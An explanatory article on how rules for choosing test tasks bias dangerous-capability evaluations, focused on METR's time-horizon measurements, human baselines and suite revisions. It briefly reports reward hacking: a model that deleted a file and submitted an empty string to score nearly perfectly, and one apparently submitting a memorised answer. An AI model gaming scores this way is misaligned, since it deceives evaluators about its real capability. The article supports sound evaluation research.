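# How the rules for choosing test tasks bias estimates of dangerous AI capabilities

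## How inclusion rules can change a capability estimate

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or working unsupervised for long stretches. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups all run such tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that many leading developers have committed to using measurements of particular capabilities to determine which safeguards a model needs. Evaluators usually run the model on a set of tasks, called a task suite, and the main result is usually some version of the share of tasks it completed.

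Evaluators can't test a model on every possible attack or research project, so they use a suite of tasks to represent the target population, which is all the tasks they want to draw a conclusion about. They collect candidate tasks and keep those that meet certain conditions, called inclusion rules, rather than sampling the population at random, since for most dangerous capabilities there is no list to sample from. Three rules are very common: a person has solved the task, its software environment runs reliably, and the test provides the tools needed to complete it. Each rule is sensible, but the tasks it excludes may be easier or harder for an AI than the ones it keeps. If so, the rule shifts the measured capability, and perhaps the measured speed of progress.

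### From a threat to a test task

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, 2025) describes how an evaluator should turn a worry into a test. In its running example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system, and fears that it could turn ordinary software developers at, say, a power station into attackers. These developers can already program and are already inside the network, so help with programming or with scouting from outside would add little. They lack the skill of moving from one machine to the next without setting off alarms, so that becomes the capability to test. The official then sets a threshold, for instance that the AI's code spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts, before anyone looks for tasks.

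If the score is too low, the official may release something dangerous, and if it is too high, developers face restrictions for no reason. Gekker and colleagues add that scores that are too high may also lead people to stop trusting the test by the time a real risk turns up. So it matters which way an inclusion rule shifts the score, as well as by how much.

In one candidate task, of a kind that the same authors describe, the model receives a program with a security hole and must exploit it to get a hidden piece of text. Submitting the text counts as success.

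Someone has to write the task or find an existing one. Reusing one from a public hacking competition is easy, but the model may have seen the solution in training. Gekker and colleagues describe a case in which a model submitted the correct hidden text without opening the file that contained it. Internet access lets the model look up a known vulnerability instead of finding one, but if the evaluator removes access, the test no longer resembles the situation of real attackers, who are online. If the evaluator writes a new task and cuts the connection, the candidate task consists of instructions, some starting files and a scoring program.

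Next, the evaluator hires a security professional to attempt the task with the same instructions and environment the AI will have, and records the attempt as a human baseline. METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, pays its testers bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. A success shows that the instructions are sufficient and that the security hole leads to the text. It also gives a working time, which is a rough measure of difficulty. The human-success rule has a good practical reason behind it, since without a human success, a model's failure is hard to interpret because the task itself could be at fault.

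The test environment also has to be reliable, because the vulnerable program must start afresh for every attempt by every model, perhaps hundreds of times. If it crashes on a third of its launches, a model that knows how to exploit it will still fail a third of the time, and the score will mix up the model's skill with the server's reliability. Such problems are common. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page, a batch of about a thousand runs should take a day, but runs often need restarting because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and the process typically takes one to two weeks or longer. An evaluator with a deadline therefore has good reason to prefer tasks that run reliably.

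The last rule is that the scaffold must provide the tools the task requires. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. If the vulnerable program can only be reached through a graphical login page, and the scaffold offers only a text command line, failure would not measure hacking skill. The rule in effect covers grading too. This candidate task passes easily because a program can compare the submitted string with the hidden one. A task such as "write a persuasive analysis of this hole" needs a human judge, so evaluators who depend on automatic scoring (grading by a program) will usually leave it out.

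### Correcting the suite and narrowing it

Suppose the hired professionals all fail to find the hidden text. The instructions may name the wrong server. If so, every model will score zero on the task, however capable it is, and deleting the task makes the suite more accurate.

Faulty tasks can also inflate scores. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that rewarded output identical to the contents of a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, submitted an empty string, and got a nearly perfect score. METR (2026) attributed the removals and modifications in its January 2026 suite revision mostly to confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that were easy to reward-hack, which means getting the points without doing the work. Removing an impossible or wrongly graded task is a valid correction whether the score rises or falls, because the task never belonged in the target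 population.

The other explanation for the failed attempts is that the task is sound, but the testers weren't skilled enough or the evaluator could afford only a day of their time when the task needs a week. Deleting the task then removes something the evaluator wanted to measure. So does excluding a realistic network because it costs too much to keep running, or an open-ended assignment because no program can grade it. Excluding sound tasks for practical reasons like these is selection. It may well be the right decision given the budget, and the evaluator needn't have misjudged any individual task, but it changes what the suite measures, usually without changing what people call the result.

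When nobody solves a task, the evaluator can't tell from that alone whether the task is broken or just very hard. Finding out takes extra work, such as asking the task's author for a complete solution or paying a stronger expert for more hours. An AI system solving the task without cheating would also settle the question, but that can't happen if a rule drops the task beforehand. Dropping the task is easier than any of these checks, so a rule meant to remove broken tasks may also remove hard ones that can be solved.

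Until an evaluator has at least roughly defined the distribution of tasks over which it wants to measure performance, it isn't clear whether discarding a task was a loss. METR saw the importance of defining this target population when it revised its suite.

### The size of the bias

Set the broken tasks aside and suppose that every candidate is valid. Let *e* be the excluded share, meaning the fraction of candidates that the rule removes. Let *K* be the model's success rate on the kept tasks and *X* its success rate on the excluded ones. Success over all the tasks is a weighted average:

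true success rate = (1 − e) × K + e × X

The suite's score is just *K*. Subtracting the truth from it gives the bias:

bias = K − [(1 − e) × K + e × X] = e × (K − X)

The bias is the share of candidate tasks excluded (*e*) times the difference between the model's success rate on kept tasks (*K*) and on excluded tasks (*X*). A rule can exclude 90% of the candidates without biasing the score if the model would have done equally well on them. If a rule excludes only 5%, the bias can't exceed five percentage points. The evaluator measures *K* and can calculate *e* by counting the rejected tasks, but *X* is usually unknown because nobody ran the model on those tasks.

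Suppose half the candidate tasks meet the inclusion rules. A model solves 60% of the included tasks and would solve 20% of the excluded ones. For a later model, the figures are 90% and 30%.

| | Kept tasks (the suite's score) | Excluded tasks | All tasks | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 60% | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Later model | 90% | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Rise | 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | |

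The suite's estimate for the earlier model is 60%, when the true figure is 40%. The suite also overstates the improvement by half, at 30 percentage points instead of 20, because the gap between scores on included and excluded tasks widened from 40 points to 60. In general, the error in the measured change equals the share of tasks excluded times the change in this gap.

If the gap between the suite's score and the true success rate on all tasks stays constant, the suite still measures improvement accurately. Suppose the later model solves 80% of the kept tasks and 40% of the excluded ones. The suite's score rises from 60% to 80%, while the true rate rises from 40% to 60%. Both models look 20 points better than they are, but the measured improvement of 20 points is correct. Such a rule is acceptable to someone who only wants to know how fast models are improving, but not to the official with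 a fixed threshold, who needs to know how capable a model is at a given time.

The gap between how well models do on the tasks evaluators keep and on those they leave out may widen over time. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for success, has driven much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. If developers train on whatever a program can grade, and evaluators keep the same kinds of task, progress should be fastest on the kept tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes how METR tried models on work that depends more on judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical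 arguments. A widening gap is fairly plausible, but these results don't establish it, because they come from a single date and can't show how fast the models' judgment is improving.

### When the excluded tasks are the easy ones

*K* can be smaller than *X*, because people and AI systems are good at different things and a human-success rule removes tasks that are hard for people. For example, a task might require noticing a contradiction between two lines in ten thousand pages of code within an afternoon. The testers run out of time, so the task is excluded, even though a model that reads quickly might have solved it easily. If a quarter of the candidate tasks are like this, and a model solves 60% of the kept tasks and 80% of the excluded ones, its success rate across all candidates is 65%, and the suite understates it by five percentage points.

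Kwa and colleagues point out that the makers of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, deliberately removed problems that the best language models of the day could already solve. This makes the tests demanding, but it biases comparisons with people against AI, because the problems were selected only for being hard for AI.

Filtering out questions that the current model solves can make a test understate capability but overstate improvement. In an idealised case, the filter removes half of all candidate questions, and the current model solves all of the removed questions and none of the rest. It scores 0% on the test, though it can solve 50% of the candidates. A later model that solves all of the removed questions and 60% of the rest scores 60%, though it can solve 80% of the candidates. The test therefore shows an improvement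 of 60 percentage points when the true improvement is 30. The direction of the error in measured capability is a poor guide to the direction of the error in measured improvement, so each needs its own evidence.

### Time horizons and doubling times

A percentage score is meaningful only for the test suite that produced it. To get a measure that is easier to compare across suites, Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. It describes the difficulty of the task rather than the AI's running time, which is typically several times shorter.

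The calculation starts from many attempts at tasks of known human length. The evaluator then fits a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the successes and failures. If *t* is the time that a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since setting *t* equal to *h* gives one half. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

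horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. These figures imply a *β* of almost exactly 1, so the odds of success are the 50% horizon *h* divided by the task length *t*. The odds are even at 59 minutes, about four to one in favour at 15 minutes, and about four to one against, or a 20% chance, on a four-hour task.

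The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 171 to 249, by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. At that pace, horizons grow about 3.3-fold each year.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its average success, over a given distribution of tasks, drops to a chosen rate. Changing which tasks are included can therefore change the horizon of the same model. The average also hides variation among tasks of similar length. METR's reference page gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on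 about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a rule excludes mostly tasks that the model always fails, the horizon goes up with no change in the model.

Excluding tasks biases the estimated time horizon if those tasks are harder or easier for models than other tasks of the same length. Dropping long tasks need not bias it, as long as the fitted curve accurately predicts models' success on them. Dropping messy tasks at every length will bias it if messiness hurts models' performance more than people's.

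The percentage example carries over fairly well to time horizons. Suppose that a rule removes half the tasks at every length, that *β* is 1, and that a model's horizon is 60 minutes on the kept tasks and 15 minutes on the excluded ones. Averaging the two curves and solving for 50% gives a true horizon of 30 minutes, the geometric mean (the square root of 60 times 15), so the suite's figure is twice the true one. If both horizons double together from then on, that ratio stays the same and the reported doubling time is correct. But suppose that over one year the kept horizon rises from 60 minutes to 240 while the excluded one rises only from 15 to 30. The true horizon then rises from 30 minutes to about 85, which is a doubling time of eight months, but the doubling time measured on the suite is six months.

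Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single horizon because tasks of equal human length vary widely in difficulty for models, and an easy or hard sample of tasks raises or lowers the estimates for all models together. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous author, found a similar pattern when reanalyzing METR's data with different human times instead of a different task list. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* reports that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, while the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. This is reassuring about errors that affect all models alike. But neither analysis can rule out a widening gap between performance on the suite and performance on tasks outside it, because neither used data from outside tasks.

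An error that scales every time horizon by the same factor matters more for some uses than for others. If every horizon were ten times too long, and horizons kept doubling every 212 days, a forecast of when models will reach a given length would be early by just over three doublings, or a little under two years. That may be tolerable in a long-range forecast, but a tenfold error could determine the answer for someone deciding this month whether a model has crossed a threshold.

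### Saturation

A suite is saturated when models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation can also make the suite understate progress. Suppose half of the candidate tasks are again excluded, and one model solves 95% of the kept tasks and 40% of the excluded ones, while its successor solves 98% and 70%. The suite shows a gain of 3 points, but the gain across all the candidates is 16.5. The same inclusion rule can therefore exaggerate progress while new models are still improving on the kept tasks, and conceal it once models solve nearly all of them.

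Time-horizon estimates now have very wide uncertainty ranges because the fitted curve crosses 50% success at task lengths where the suite has few tasks or none. In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, as no task exceeded 30 hours.

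Estimates in this region can also fall when a model's results improve. In a March 2026 analysis, METR counted Claude Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, and the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. If there had been plenty of long tasks, the results on them would have constrained the curve.

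The obvious remedy is to use longer and harder tasks. METR's progress report for February 2026 (METR, 2026) described even its enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" and needing such tasks, and by May the reference page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and judged that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which take the most work to put through the three rules. A week-long task needs a tester who will spend a week on it and succeed, an environment that keeps running throughout, and a way to grade the result. The tasks that could still separate the strongest models are therefore among the most likely to be left out.

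## Requiring a human success in METR's time-horizon tests

METR's time horizons depend on human successes in two ways. A task could enter the original suite only if a person had completed it, and METR then estimated the task's length from the times of successful attempts. There is little data on which tasks the entry rule excluded, but several people have tried to measure the error that the timing rule causes when METR converts a model's results into hours.

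### The tasks and the people who tried them

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of 170 tasks from three collections. (This is a later version of METR's paper, with a doubling time of 207 days instead of the original 212.) HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench consists of research problems in machine learning. METR wrote the third collection, SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), because the other tasks were too long to measure weak early models such as GPT-2. One SWAA task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

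| Collection | Tasks | Human length | Testers | How METR set the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside contractors | Successful attempts, or an estimate |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Outside contractors | Fixed at 8 hours |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff | Successful attempts |

Before using a task, METR had at least one person complete it from the instructions provided. That person could be a member of staff, or someone working under looser conditions than the official testers, and METR left such attempts out of its human timings. So a task could pass the rule and still have no usable time. For 21 HCAST tasks researchers estimated the length instead, using trial runs and the times of similar tasks. The other 148 had timed human attempts. (These figures add up to 169, one short of the paper's own total.)

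For SWAA, the number of rejected tasks is known. METR staff wrote 71 tasks without running any models on them, then dropped the five that more than one tester had failed. Dropping 7% of the candidates can't have changed a model's success rate on this collection by more than seven percentage points. Even a change that large would hardly affect the trend. METR (2026) notes that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds.

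Kwa and colleagues don't report how many of the longer candidate tasks failed the rule, so the excluded share is unknown where it could matter most. The need for human successes also influenced which tasks people wrote. Very few tasks in the suite heavily penalize a single mistake, which Kwa and colleagues attribute partly to the cost of human baselines. If one slip ruins a day's work, METR may have to pay for several days of work to get one success. In a 2025 reply to a critic, Thomas Kwa said baselining had already cost over $150,000. A count of rejected tasks would miss this kind of selection because the excluded tasks were never written. The selection probably makes the models look more capable, since they did worse on tasks with more real-world complications of this sort, but nobody has measured by how much.

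The outside contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them for up to eight hours on a task, plus bonuses for success and speed, and they could give up. Kwa and colleagues concede that the pay scheme encouraged people to make a quick guess or quit early, because they could expect to earn more on another task.

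RE-Bench's testers had eight hours to get the best score they could, so they could not fail a task the way HCAST's testers could. For models, METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours. Those people were allowed AI tools, which may have made the pass mark somewhat too high.

### Task length from successful attempts

Kwa and colleagues count 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, with 286 successes, and 249 SWAA attempts, with 236 successes, for a total of 807 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. But the appendix says the 286 successes came from about 460 attempts. This smaller total appears in the description of HCAST alone, so the most likely explanation is that the 558 includes RE-Bench attempts, which had no pass mark and added no successes. METR also screened out some attempts for problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, which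 may explain part of the gap. Using the appendix's total, the success rate on HCAST was about 62%, whereas dividing 286 by 558 gives 51%. With either total, well over 150 attempts at the longer tasks contributed nothing to METR's task lengths.

METR set the length of each HCAST or SWAA task to the geometric mean of the successful human times (for *n* times, the *n*th root of their product). If one person needs 1 hour and another 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. Human times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a few very slow attempts would dominate an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better. According to METR, ordinary averages would be about 25% higher, so the choice slightly affects the level.

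Discarding the failures is harder to justify, but METR gave two reasons for it. First, it had too few attempts per task to estimate how people's chance of success grows with the time they spend. Second, many people seemed to have failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption.

The second reason is partly right. If a web developer abandons a cryptography puzzle after six hours, that is weak evidence about how long a cryptographer would need, and METR wants the time of someone who knows the field. But a failure can also mean that the task is hard. Suppose a task requires a lucky guess. The testers who guess right finish quickly, and their times set the task's official length. METR excludes those who guess wrong, although a model faces the same odds. Kwa and colleagues accept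 that using only successes makes tasks look too short and so understates what models can do. They expect the effect to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

### Counting the people who gave up

Suppose two testers finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and two others give up after 6 hours. If only the successes count, the task's length is the square root of 2 × 4, or about 2.8 hours.

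The two who gave up also provide information, since each would have needed more than 6 hours. Counting them as finished when they quit gives a length of 4.1 hours (the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 6 × 6), which is still too short. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics used in medical research when some patients outlive the study, can handle times known only to exceed some value. It finds the distribution under which all four observations (2 hours, 4 hours, and two times longer than 6 hours) are most probable. With a log-normal distribution, the best fit has a typical time of about 5.6 hours, double the length calculated from the successes alone.

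Four attempts are far too few for a precise answer, and if one of the testers quit out of boredom, the right figure is between 2.8 and 5.6 hours. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks like this one has a 50% time horizon of 2.8 hours if METR ignores the two human failures and 5.6 hours if it counts them. The model's performance is the same in both cases, and only the length assigned to the task changes. In the logistic formula, task length appears only as a ratio to the horizon, so doubling every length doubles every horizon.

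The eight-hour limit makes the problem worse for hard tasks. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025) imagines one task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100, with every time in the range equally likely. If METR stops everyone at eight hours and keeps only the successes, both tasks get a recorded length of about 4 hours. Without the limit, the geometric means would be nearly 5 hours and 39 hours. More than three quarters of testers would finish the first task in time and only 7% would finish the second, so the failures would easily distinguish the two, but METR's task lengths don't use them.

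Kwa and colleagues did use human failures to compute a time horizon for the testers, as if they were a model. People paid for up to eight hours per task should have a horizon of around eight hours. The result was about 90 minutes, less than the 110 minutes the same paper gives for OpenAI's o3. METR considers the human figure artificially low because many of the failures seemed to result from the pay scheme.

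The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses these failures more ambitiously, to estimate the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's testers. This is the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one. It doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The crossing point can move this fast because the required success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the human curve is only a little shallower than the model's, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point to much longer tasks. For example, with a slope *β* of 1 for the model and 0.72 for people, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon produces about 3.6 doublings of the crossing point, which happens to match the ratio of 6.8 to 1.9.

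The crossing point is a reasonable measure, and closer to what most people mean by "better than humans". But it is very sensitive to the human curve at long task lengths, where METR's contractors had the strongest reasons to quit. A different pay scheme could substantially change the measured date of human-level performance.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler kept METR's definition of the time horizon but changed how the human times enter the calculation. METR treats each task's length as known exactly. The reanalysis accounted for failed attempts, the uncertainty from having few attempts per task, and the rough length estimates for tasks that no tester completed successfully. It included these adjustments when estimating the horizons and the doubling time.

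Counting failed attempts raised time horizons by 28–47%, less than the doubling in the example above, where half the testers gave up after the two successful testers had finished. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. ErnestScribbler also found that if all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one tester typically differs from another, horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

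The doubling time still changed by less than 10% throughout, as expected from the size of the correction for failures. Even if correcting for failures raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the extra growth would be a fifth of one doubling. METR measured more than 14 doublings between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could change the doubling time but couldn't be tested with the available data. Stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks, either because METR assigned them that way or because weaker testers dropped the hard tasks and stronger ones completed them. For example, an easy task might take 10 minutes, and a hard one might take an average tester 8 hours but a very good tester 4. If only very good testers finish the hard task, METR's data show it as 24 times as long as the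 easy one, although it is 48 times as long for an average tester. A model that progresses from the easy task to the hard one has then gone through 5.6 doublings, but METR's data show only 4.6, so the measured doubling time is 22% too long.

Testing for this requires knowing who attempted which task. If the people who worked on hard tasks were unusually fast on the tasks they shared with others, one could correct for that. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data. Until someone runs the test, the "less than 10%" figure covers only the errors that the reanalysis examined.

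### Noise in the recorded lengths

Failed attempts make METR's horizons too low, but random errors in task length make them too high for the strongest models. In its March 2026 analysis, METR compared repeated attempts at the same task and concluded that 80% of individual times fall within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four per task, and if two succeed, averaging their times shrinks the error to roughly a factor of 2. METR also checked researchers' estimates of task length on tasks that testers had completed, and found that 80% fall within a factor of 4.

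Even when errors in recorded task times are random, the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times were overestimated. If the suite contains a dozen tasks that really take 8 hours, some will be recorded as 4 hours and some as 20. The ones recorded as 20 hours then make up a good part of the suite's "20-hour tasks", and a model that solves them seems to have a longer horizon than it does. The same kind of error makes the 80% horizon too short, because a strong model can fail a hard task that METR has recorded as short, when it should almost never fail tasks of that length.

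METR couldn't remove the noise, so it measured the effect of adding more. It generated 200 noisier versions of the data at each of several noise levels, fitted horizons to all of them, and extrapolated the trend back to estimate the horizon without noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Overall, METR suggests a reduction of about 30% for the strongest models, though it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The correction had no substantial effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. It would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%.

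This method is fragile. When METR added about as much noise as it believed the data already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. In a simpler check, treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons still exceeded 8 hours, so the long horizons don't depend on a few tasks whose lengths were wildly overestimated.

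METR's analysis left out failed human attempts. Correcting for those failures raises a horizon by 28–47%, and correcting for noise then cuts it by 30%, for a net change of between −10% and +3%. The two errors may therefore roughly cancel for the strongest models, but that would be a coincidence, and both estimates are uncertain. With METR's full range for the noise, the net result could be anywhere from half the published horizon to one and a half times it. For models before Opus 4.5, only the upward correction for failures applies.

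Researchers' estimates of task length may be biased as well as noisy. No tester completed abstractapplic's task under METR's timed conditions, so its estimated length rested mainly on the hours reported by a playtester abstractapplic had recruited. METR paid both of them more for a higher number. abstractapplic vouches for the report's honesty but distrusts the incentive, and notes that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one. When abstractapplic removed all tasks with estimated lengths and refitted the trend, almost nothing changed, possibly because models at the time failed nearly all of these tasks. A task that every model fails affects the fit about equally whether its length is recorded as 10 hours or 18.

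That protection has weakened as models have improved. Cotra observed in March 2026 that times for the longest tasks were more often guessed than measured, and by then the best models' time horizons had reached the length of those tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the enlarged suite METR used in 2026 had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

### Which errors could change the trend

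The choice of testers can produce a very large error, but it scales all horizons equally and so doesn't change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors several real issues from one of METR's software projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to an hour of work by a capable newcomer. Someone who reads it as an hour of an experienced employee's time will overrate the model by far more than discarding failed human attempts could lead them to underrate it.

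Errors in the recorded task lengths bias the doubling time only if they differ proportionally between short and long tasks, and the wide range of lengths in the suite reduces their effect. METR estimates that the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. Suppose the longest tasks really take twice as long as recorded, the shortest are correct, and the error grows evenly in between. Models whose time horizons have grown across the whole range would then have gone through 14.3 doublings instead of 13.3. Even this large error would change the long-run doubling time by only 7%, from 207 days to about 193.

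Errors in human times can matter a great deal over a narrower range. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from open-source software, using estimates of how long an engineer with a few hours' knowledge of the code would need. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR's contractors had taken much longer than estimated to fix the easiest of these bugs, so the weaker models' horizons were probably too short, which made progress look too fast. Kwa and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, but it is the clearest example in their data of how errors in human times could distort a growth rate.

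METR's own short tasks have a related problem. After watching recordings of 50 attempts, Kwa and colleagues estimated that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This adds minutes to a task without making it harder for a model. It may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

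The recent growth rate is the most vulnerable to error, because it rests on few doublings and on the tasks with the least reliable human times. If noise has inflated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and METR's 30% reduction is right, measured growth falls by about half a doubling. That makes the doubling time about 4% longer when comparing only that model with GPT-2, but about 20% longer over a recent period with three measured doublings. Discarding failed human attempts and using unusually strong testers would have the opposite effect, since both make long tasks look shorter than they are. METR's January note reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

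## How changing METR's task list changed the growth rate

In January 2026, METR replaced its task suite with a larger one and published the old and new results side by side. Many of the same models appear in both sets of results, so the comparison shows fairly directly how much the choice of tasks affects measured growth. The new task list shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which kept the task list and varied only the human times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

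### What METR added and removed

METR removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. It also updated 53 of the tasks it kept, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new human completion time, and 13 both. That leaves 102 tasks unchanged, less than half of the new suite.

The removals and redefinitions mostly corrected faulty tasks, and could have moved scores either way. The 73 additions are better evidence about inclusion rules. They are all HCAST tasks that METR left out of its original paper and that later passed its quality checks. METR doesn't say how many had failed a check by early 2025 and how many hadn't yet been checked. If all 73 count as candidates at that time, the original suite excluded at least 30% of its candidates (73 of 243), so the bias could be large. Evaluators rarely learn how a model would have done on excluded tasks, but METR later ran models on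 these.

METR sorts its tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so the added tasks don't count quite in proportion to their number. A family of four tasks, for example, has twice the total weight of a family of one.

The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 before. The extra precision therefore depends on estimated task lengths, and the confidence intervals don't include the error in those estimates.

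### Faster growth since 2023

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | None |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 21% shorter |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 19% shorter |

A 21% shorter doubling time means 26% more doublings a year. For models released since 2023, time horizons grew about 4.6-fold a year on the old task suite and 6.9-fold on the new one.

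The trend became steeper because older models' estimates fell and newer models' estimates rose:

| Model | Horizon, old suite | Horizon, new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
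| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the logarithmic scale that METR uses for its trend, a 57% fall is about twice as large as a 55% rise (1.2 doublings versus 0.6). When a straight line is fitted to these seven models, the two versions of GPT-4 account for about three quarters of the increase in its slope. So the faster growth came more from GPT-4 doing worse on the new tasks than from new models doing better than expected on them.

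The 2019–2025 figure is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because running these models on the new suite would have required major changes to the scaffold. These three estimates strongly influence the slope of the long trend, and they are the same in both versions. Moving GPT-4's estimate hardly changes that slope, because GPT-4 is near the middle of the long series, but it has more effect on the trend that begins in 2023, where GPT-4 is at the start. METR found that a straight line fits the long trend slightly less well than before.

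### Separating the tasks from the software

At the same time, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, leaving out some that were no longer available and some that had been far from the best when they came out.

To isolate the software, METR ran three models on both suites with both programs. Their 50% horizons, in minutes, were:

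| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With the old tasks and old software, o3's horizon is 3.4 doublings longer than GPT-4o's. Changing only the software makes the difference 3.7 doublings, changing only the tasks makes it 4.3, and changing both makes it 4.6. Changing the tasks therefore added about 0.9 doublings, and changing the software added about 0.3. This split is rough because it uses only two models and METR rounded the horizons on the new tasks to whole minutes.

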